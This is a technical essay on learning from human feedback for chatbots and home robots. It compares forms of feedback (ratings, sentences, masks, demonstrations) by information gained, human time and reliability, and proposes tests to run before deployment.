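Chatbot users often comment on answers without being asked, for example by writing "could you label the y-axis?" after receiving an unlabelled plot. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested such comments as training material in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They collected answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones, either using the complaint or working only from the original request. They then trained two smaller models on sets of 20,000 conversations.

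Using the complaint to rewrite the answer raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered scores in all four comparisons, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. Rewriting the answer without the complaint was safer on WildBench.

Some of the comments are hard to classify. GPT-4o-mini put only 49% of users' messages in the right category when it had to distinguish four types of complaint, as well as praise and no feedback. Praise can be misleading, because some users gave it when the chatbot went along with inappropriate requests. Other comments apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The model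 they used as a filter classified only 47.9% of real complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that comments only look like a poor signal because of how researchers score the answers. They kept the generally valid complaints and had two models revise the answers with and without them. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. But when only the revision made with the complaint resolved the issue, an AI judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

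This is a serious objection to scoring by AI judges, but it doesn't overturn the training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. They also counted a revision as successful if it addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. For real conversations, human checks agreed only weakly with the program that made this judgment (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

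Their test with planted errors is cleaner (kappa of 0.81) and compares a binary signal with two kinds of sentence. The table shows how often each model repaired the error.

| Feedback | Larger model (%) | Smaller model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Telling the smaller model only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. Someone who distrusts the details of users' comments can therefore keep only the signal that something was wrong and still get some of the benefit. However, all of these messages were accurate, and a confident but mistaken correction could do more harm than a mistaken thumbs down.

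Casual wording seems to be a smaller problem than wrong or personal content. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a model trained on comments in the style of ordinary users scored 2.5 points lower in maths than one trained on comments in the style of a professional reviewer, but still 5.8 points higher than the untrained model. A language model wrote both sets of comments, so the comparison leaves out most of the mistakes real users make.

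### When the feedback stops

A policy that receives feedback as an input may come to rely on it so heavily that it can do little without it. Removing the teacher at test time exposes this problem, as it did for the robot in *Good Time to Ask* that had always had help and for two of the agents in *FOSSIL*.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found the same weakness in language models. Their model answers a question, receives a written critique and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second answer but barely improved the first. The first answer matters more because a model in use usually receives no critique.

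Their main fix is to train the model to give its improved second answer from the original question alone. They weight each answer by its reward minus an average reward, and the choice of average matters. Suppose the model makes eight second attempts, each with a 95% chance of being right. All eight will be right in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of cases. If the average is taken over these same attempts, every weight is then zero and the model learns nothing from them.

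Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the first attempts. If 30% of those were right, each correct second answer counts for 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and learning continues until the first attempts are right as well. A separate method trains the model to predict the critique. Both methods did better than the standard ones on puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

This works for lessons that stay true. If a robot takes a certain kind of route when given a sentence of feedback, it could learn in the same way to take that kind of route without the sentence. But it can't learn in advance where the apple is today. For facts like that, the designer has to train the robot to act without feedback, for example by having the teacher present in only some training episodes, and accept that it will do worse without the teacher.

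### Four tests before deployment

1. **Swap the spurious cue.** List what always accompanied good behaviour in training, such as a colour, a background or a neighbouring object, and reverse it. For a choice between two clips, accuracy near 50% means the model can't separate the cue from the goal. Accuracy far below 50% means it follows the cue.

2. **Corrupt the feedback.** Flip labels, shift masks and change words at several error rates, and put some of the errors on the hard cases. Keep everything else the same. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this for robot instructions by replacing either a noun or the whole sentence while the robot and objects start from identical positions. If a random sentence makes no difference, the policy wasn't using the sentence in the first place.

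3. **Paraphrase it.** Most of the evidence here concerns instructions, but feedback in words faces the same problem. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on reworded instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across robot policies, a much wider spread than on the original wording. The policy that coped best with visual changes came only fourth. On real robots, *ATOM-Bench* (2026) reports a fall from 78.3% to 71.7%, though with six tasks and ten set-ups each this may be only four attempts out of 60. Reward models need the test too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) scores the same robot recording under different wordings of the task, and finds that models trained specifically to give rewards are steadier than general-purpose ones. It treats accuracy and steadiness as separate properties, so a high accuracy score is no substitute for this test.

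4. **Remove it.** Run the agent with no feedback at all and compare it with one that never had any. If it does worse than that agent, it has come to depend on its teacher. Repeat the test with the teacher present part of the time, at the rate the owner is likely to manage.

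## Choosing a form and checking the choice

A designer can choose a form of feedback in six steps:

1. Name what the agent lacks: a verdict on its behaviour, a location or a reason.
2. List the forms that can carry this information.
3. Estimate how long a message takes and how many messages the agent will need.
4. Compare the remaining forms in a small trial.
5. Test the best candidates with wrong, reworded and missing feedback.
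6. Choose one form, or a mixture if the agent needs different information at different times.

### What the agent lacks

Watching a few failed attempts is often enough for the first two steps, and it can rule out a form before anyone collects data.

| What the agent lacks | Example | Forms to try |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | The robot can tidy in several ways, but its owner likes only one of them | Yes or no, choice between two clips |
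| A location | The robot heads for the tomato instead of the apple | Click, mask, short sentence |
| A reason | The owner rejects a clip that was both slow and unhygienic | Sentence, separate yes-or-no answers about named qualities |

The most useful content can differ even between similar tasks. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write four kinds of description for recorded robot demonstrations, covering the motion, the scene, the arm's posture and the purpose of each step. They then trained robot policies on each kind of description, and on short task labels alone.

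Across 17 simulated kitchen tasks, the policy with short labels succeeded 44% of the time. Motion descriptions were the best single kind of description, with a success rate of 46%, and picking the best kind for each task raised the rate to 52%. For closing a toaster oven, motion descriptions raised success from 60% to 74%, while descriptions of purpose lowered it to 40%.

The 52% is optimistic, because picking the highest of several results for each task favors lucky ones. A small model that wrote a suitable description from the first camera images reached 49%. Choosing a kind of description at random gave 46.6% with the same policy, so only part of the gain came from choosing well. No person gave feedback in this study, so it is evidence about the content of feedback rather than its form. It is still a good reason not to assume that a form's result on one task holds for the rest.

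### The price of a question

The human effort a form of feedback requires depends on the number of answers as well as the time each one takes. Coroiu and colleagues point out that yes-or-no ratings are quick but that an agent needs more of them. The number of questions also depends on how heavily the designer penalises asking during training, and *Good Time to Ask* hardly penalised it at all.

Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, varied this penalty. Their simulated robot had to reach a given point in a building. At each step it could continue alone or have an expert, played by a route planner, choose the move.

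| Weight of the penalty for help | Share of moves by the expert (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 91 |
| 1 | 13 | 62 |
| No expert available | 0 | 52 |

Raising the expert's share from 13% to 30% increased success by 28 points, but raising it further to 71% added only five more. A designer should therefore try several penalties for asking before comparing forms of feedback, because a robot with almost no penalty asks so often that every form seems to require a lot of work from the expert.

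Improving the question can also take less effort than changing the form of feedback. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, telling people which aim the robot was unsure about reduced their workload, and the robot learned significantly more from ten comparisons.

### A fair comparison

A trial comparing forms of feedback should use the same learner for each, with the same starting network, training time and tuning effort. Only the part that reads the feedback should differ. The amount of feedback is harder to equalise. Comparing the forms at equal numbers of messages shows how much one message helps. Comparing them at equal minutes of a person's time shows how that person should use the time, so a good trial reports both comparisons.

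*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows why it matters to compare feedback methods over equal time. In this 2025 study, ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of clips and one for comparing whole groups. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the group tool, an advantage that would have been hidden if the tools had been compared at equal numbers of preferences. The group tool also led to better policies in seven of ten sessions, but if the tools were equally good, a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about one time in six.

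Papers don't always make clear how much human work the feedback took. *MAVRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several types of feedback, describes its budget as the same number of samples for each type, but its grid worlds use 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration. Unequal numbers can be sensible, since a demonstration takes longer than a stop signal, but readers can't tell whether the human work was equal without knowing how long each type took.

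Forms of feedback can differ in how much information they carry, so comparing them takes two tests. In the first, every form carries the same facts. For example, "far away, top left" could be a sentence, two choices from a menu or a rough box on the image. This isolates the effect of the form. In the second, people use each form as they naturally would, which measures the combined effect of form and information that a user would get.

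Each form of feedback needs several training runs because results vary by chance. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With three runs per form, a difference between two forms has to exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant. With five runs the threshold is about seven points, and with ten it is about five.

Real people should supply at least part of the data. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots. Unlike the simulated teacher, they often gave different ratings to clips with similar total rewards. Some of these differences may be errors, and others may reflect preferences that the programmed reward leaves out. A practical compromise is to collect a few hundred messages from people in each form, have half the people start with each form, and measure how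 long they take and how many errors they make. The simulated teacher can then use those figures instead of guesses.

### Six types of feedback, 10,000 examples each

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues came close to several of these rules. They used a program to generate six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. They used ten environments: six with simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks.

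Each feedback type supplied 10,000 examples. For most types, an example was based on clips of up to 50 steps, but for descriptions it was a cluster of similar situations. For each type, the team trained a reward model using the same kind of network, then trained a policy on the model's scores. The team repeated this with five separately generated datasets.

No feedback type was best in every environment. The two descriptive types were generally the best, but demonstrations worked best for the swimmer. In three environments, some types matched the expert policies that had supplied the data. Comparisons, the usual choice in this field, were never clearly superior. The descriptions were numbers, so their better results are only weak evidence of how well sentences would work.

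The accuracy of a reward model was a poor predictor of how well the policy trained on it performed. Reward models for the simulated humanoid correlated weakly with the true reward but still produced nearly expert behaviour, while those for the four-legged "ant" correlated strongly and produced mediocre behaviour. A small trial should therefore include training and testing a policy.

Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types matched the best single type for a running robot, but did no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

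The study's main weakness is that it compared feedback types using equal numbers of examples rather than equal amounts of human time. If a rating took five seconds and a demonstration 30 (both assumed), 10,000 ratings would take 14 hours and 10,000 demonstrations 83 hours. A feedback type that performed slightly better in this study could therefore perform much worse per hour of human work.

### Allowing for unreliable answers

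People are more reliable in some forms than in others, and a learner that ignores this can draw the wrong conclusions from good data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this with a reliability coefficient β in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}$$

At β = 0 the person guesses, and as β increases, the person picks the better clip more reliably. Many systems simply set β to 1.

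Suppose one of two clips is worth two points more to the owner, the robot doesn't know which, and the owner picks the better clip 80% of the time. The correct coefficient is β = ln(0.8/0.2)/2 = 0.69, and after one answer the robot should be 80% certain that the chosen clip is better. If it assumes β = 5, it will be 99.995% certain, even though such answers are wrong one time in five.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking for feedback on four goals the robot already knew, with five answers for each. In simulated grid worlds, the estimated value worked better for learning than β = 1 when the feedback was poor. Overestimating the feedback's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. The estimate also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism.

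Demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback when the teacher was highly reliable, and comparisons were the most informative when the teacher was not. A careless demonstrator can do many uninformative things, but a comparison offers only two options, and the robot can choose informative ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains that with a perfectly reliable teacher, all the types of feedback it considers reduce to statements that one behaviour is at least as good as another.

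Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. The study doesn't show how large the benefit would be in a home, because it had so few people and such awkward controls.

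The same check would work for all three forms. The designer asks each person about 20 questions in each form, all with known answers, and counts the wrong yes-or-no answers, badly placed masks and incorrect statements. Twenty questions give only a rough estimate. If 16 answers are right, the true accuracy could be from about 56% to 94%. Since overestimating accuracy does more damage than underestimating it, the designer should use a value towards the lower end of that range.

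### Information per second

The agent can also choose the form itself, one question at a time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that a robot request whichever type of feedback it expects to be most informative. Adding the person's time gives a simple rule:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \frac{G_f}{c_f}$$

Here *G_f* is the information the agent expects to gain from form *f*, in bits, and *c_f* is the expected time in seconds. *Beyond Labels* (2026) applies this kind of rule to annotators who either rank a set of items or select one of them. The paper uses measured answer times, which grow with the size of the set.

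Suppose an apple is equally likely to be in any of 16 places, so the robot needs four bits of information to locate it. A yes-or-no answer halves the number of possible places. Assume that a sentence narrows them down to two and that a mask identifies the right one. The times, in seconds, are the earlier estimates for an owner who has to turn to a screen.

| Form | Seconds (assumed) | Bits with 16 places left | Bits per second | Bits with 2 places left | Bits per second |
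|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Spoken sentence | 6.8 | 3 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Mask with SAM | 17 | 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.06 |

The robot should ask for a sentence first, then a yes-or-no answer. This takes 10.8 seconds, compared with 16 for four yes-or-no answers and 17 for the mask. But if one yes-or-no answer in ten is wrong, each carries only 0.53 bits, or 0.13 bits per second, and a second sentence is the better choice, provided it is correct.

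The rule depends on accurate estimates of how much each answer will contribute. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, for example, yes-or-no confirmations after a description brought no improvement.

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, built a robot learner that chooses between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no judgements. It divides the expected information by the logarithm of the cost:

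$$f^* = \arg\max_f \frac{G_f}{\ln c_f}$$

The team used example costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes or no. Taking the logarithm makes a demonstration only 1.9 times as costly as a yes or no, instead of four times. This ratio also depends on the unit, so multiplying all the costs by ten reduces it to 1.35. A cost of exactly 1 would mean dividing by zero. Dividing by the cost itself, rather than its logarithm, avoids these problems.

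When all types of feedback had the same cost, the robot usually requested one demonstration and then mostly comparisons. With the example costs, it asked more yes-or-no questions, starting at a point that varied by task. On average it learned better than robots restricted to one type of feedback and a robot that always started with three demonstrations and then switched to comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration adds little to the first. The teacher was a program that always gave the best available answer.

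People also ignore some requests. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, include the probability ψ of getting an answer:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \left( \frac{\psi_f \, G_f}{c_f} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_f + \epsilon}} \right)$$

The paper's equation divides by the information gain, but its text describes choosing the most informative format, so the version above multiplies by it. The second term favors formats the robot has rarely received. Here *t* is the current round number, *n_f* is the number of times the robot has received format *f*, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

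In the apple example, suppose the owner answers 90% of yes-or-no questions but only half of the requests for a sentence. The first term is then 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for yes or no, slightly higher than the 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22 for a sentence. In round ten, however, the second term would be about 1.5 for a format received once and 0.5 for one received eight times. This difference would almost entirely determine the choice, so a designer who measures information in bits per second has to scale the second term down.

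Anand and Saisubramanian tested their method on four simulated tasks in which the robot had to avoid damage such as broken vases. The method did as well as or better than other ways of choosing the format. Among single formats, corrections needed the fewest answers. Approving or disapproving of actions needed many more but worked considerably better when combined with corrections. The best order of two formats differed between tasks, which supports letting the robot choose as it learns.

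These simulated answers were always immediate and accurate. Neither this system nor *INQUIRE* offered masks or free sentences, so the results support mixing feedback types in general, not a particular mix of the three forms. Some evidence comes from real experts working with software agents. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), experts could edit the agent's files and plans as well as send messages. Learning from both the edits and the messages increased the gain by 3.0% in writing tasks and 7.6% in data visualisation, compared with learning from messages alone.

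### One hour with a home robot

Suppose a robot arrives in a new kitchen and its owner has one hour to answer its questions. The designer has already trained a version of the robot for each form of feedback, using a simulated teacher. The gains in the table come from *Good Time to Ask* and are measured against a robot without feedback, for known objects in new kitchens. The other figures assume that each answer takes as long as estimated earlier, that every search takes 100 steps, and that the robot asks 42 questions per search, the rate measured with masks in new kitchens.

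| Form | Seconds per search | Searches per hour | Gain in success, points | Extra successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 168 | 21.4 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Spoken sentence | 286 | 12.6 | 44.6 | 5.6 |
| Mask with SAM, 14 seconds to mark | 714 | 5.0 | 52.8 | 2.7 |
| One-click mask, if accurate | 269 | 13.4 | 52.8 | 7.1 |
| One-click mask, if rough | 269 | 13.4 | 40.4 | 5.4 |

Masks give a higher success rate than sentences in this setting, but they repay their extra time only up to a point. The two forms yield equally many extra successes per hour when their times are in the same ratio as their gains:

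$$t_{\text{mask}} = 6.8 \times \frac{52.8}{44.6} \approx 8.0 \text{ seconds}$$

An accurate mask can therefore take at most 1.2 seconds longer than a spoken sentence. A mask that takes 17 seconds is much too slow, but one that takes 6.4 seconds is the best choice. If the one-click mask is rough, the limit falls to 6.2 seconds, and the sentence is slightly better. An owner who types needs 14.5 seconds per sentence, which raises the limit for an accurate mask to about 17 seconds. Masks made with SAM would then be about as good a use of the hour as typed sentences.

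For new objects in new kitchens, masks gained 14.4 points and sentences gained 30.7. To be the better choice there, a mask would have to take less than 3.2 seconds, including the three seconds it takes to turn to the screen. If both forms took equally long, masks would be the better choice only if at least two thirds of the searches were for familiar objects. All of these limits depend on success rates that could change with another training run.

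The calculation changes if the owner wants a fixed number of searches instead of the most apples found per hour. Using SAM masks instead of sentences takes the owner 428 more seconds per search and raises success by 8.2 percentage points. Each additional apple found therefore takes the owner 428/0.082 ≈ 5,200 seconds, or 87 minutes.

Answering 42 questions per search isn't worthwhile with any of these forms. Even with spoken sentences, the owner spends nearly five minutes per search and could probably fetch the apple sooner. If the robot needed only four answers per search, the owner would spend 27 seconds with sentences and 68 with SAM masks. Reducing the number of questions is therefore at least as important as choosing the form.

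### Answers that last

Keeping the answers is one way to reduce it. The navigator built by Sheng and colleagues asks questions in its own words and links the answers to places. A record can contain a position, a description, earlier camera images and the dialogue. The table compares three conditions on the same 100 tasks with written directions.

| Navigator and condition | Questions per task | Success (%) | SPL (%) |
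|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first visit without questions | 0 | 86 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, first visit with questions | 1.66 | 100 | 82.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, return visit with stored records | 0 | 100 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, first visit without questions | 0 | 55 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, first visit with questions | 3.21 | 98 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, return visit with stored records | 0 | 99 | 86.0 |

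At 6.8 seconds per spoken answer, a person would take about 11 seconds to answer 1.66 questions. If the agent then used the records on nine return visits, the answering time would average about one second per visit.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the stored answers, because the return visits repeated the same tasks and the records also held images and the layout from the first visit. Sheng and colleagues didn't test return visits with records from a first visit in which the system asked no questions. People helped only when the system ran on a real robot. On one return trip, a door that had been open when the robot left was closed, so the robot asked someone to open it.

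The best form may be different if the robot will reuse the answer. A sentence such as "the apples are in the bowl by the window" is easy to find with a text search and applies from any viewpoint. A mask applies to only one camera frame, unless the robot uses depth measurements to convert it into a position in the room. A "yes" has to be stored with its question to be useful. Stored answers can also go out of date, and a wrong one can spoil many tasks, so each record needs a date and the robot needs a way to correct it. Sheng and colleagues' navigator can revise or retire its records.

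An answer that takes more effort to give can be worthwhile if the robot can reuse it. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a rule for weighing the effort of a demonstration against its expected benefit for all remaining tasks. By the same reasoning, a mask that takes 82 seconds to draw by hand, but that the robot can use in 12 searches, takes the owner no more time per search than speaking a new sentence each time.
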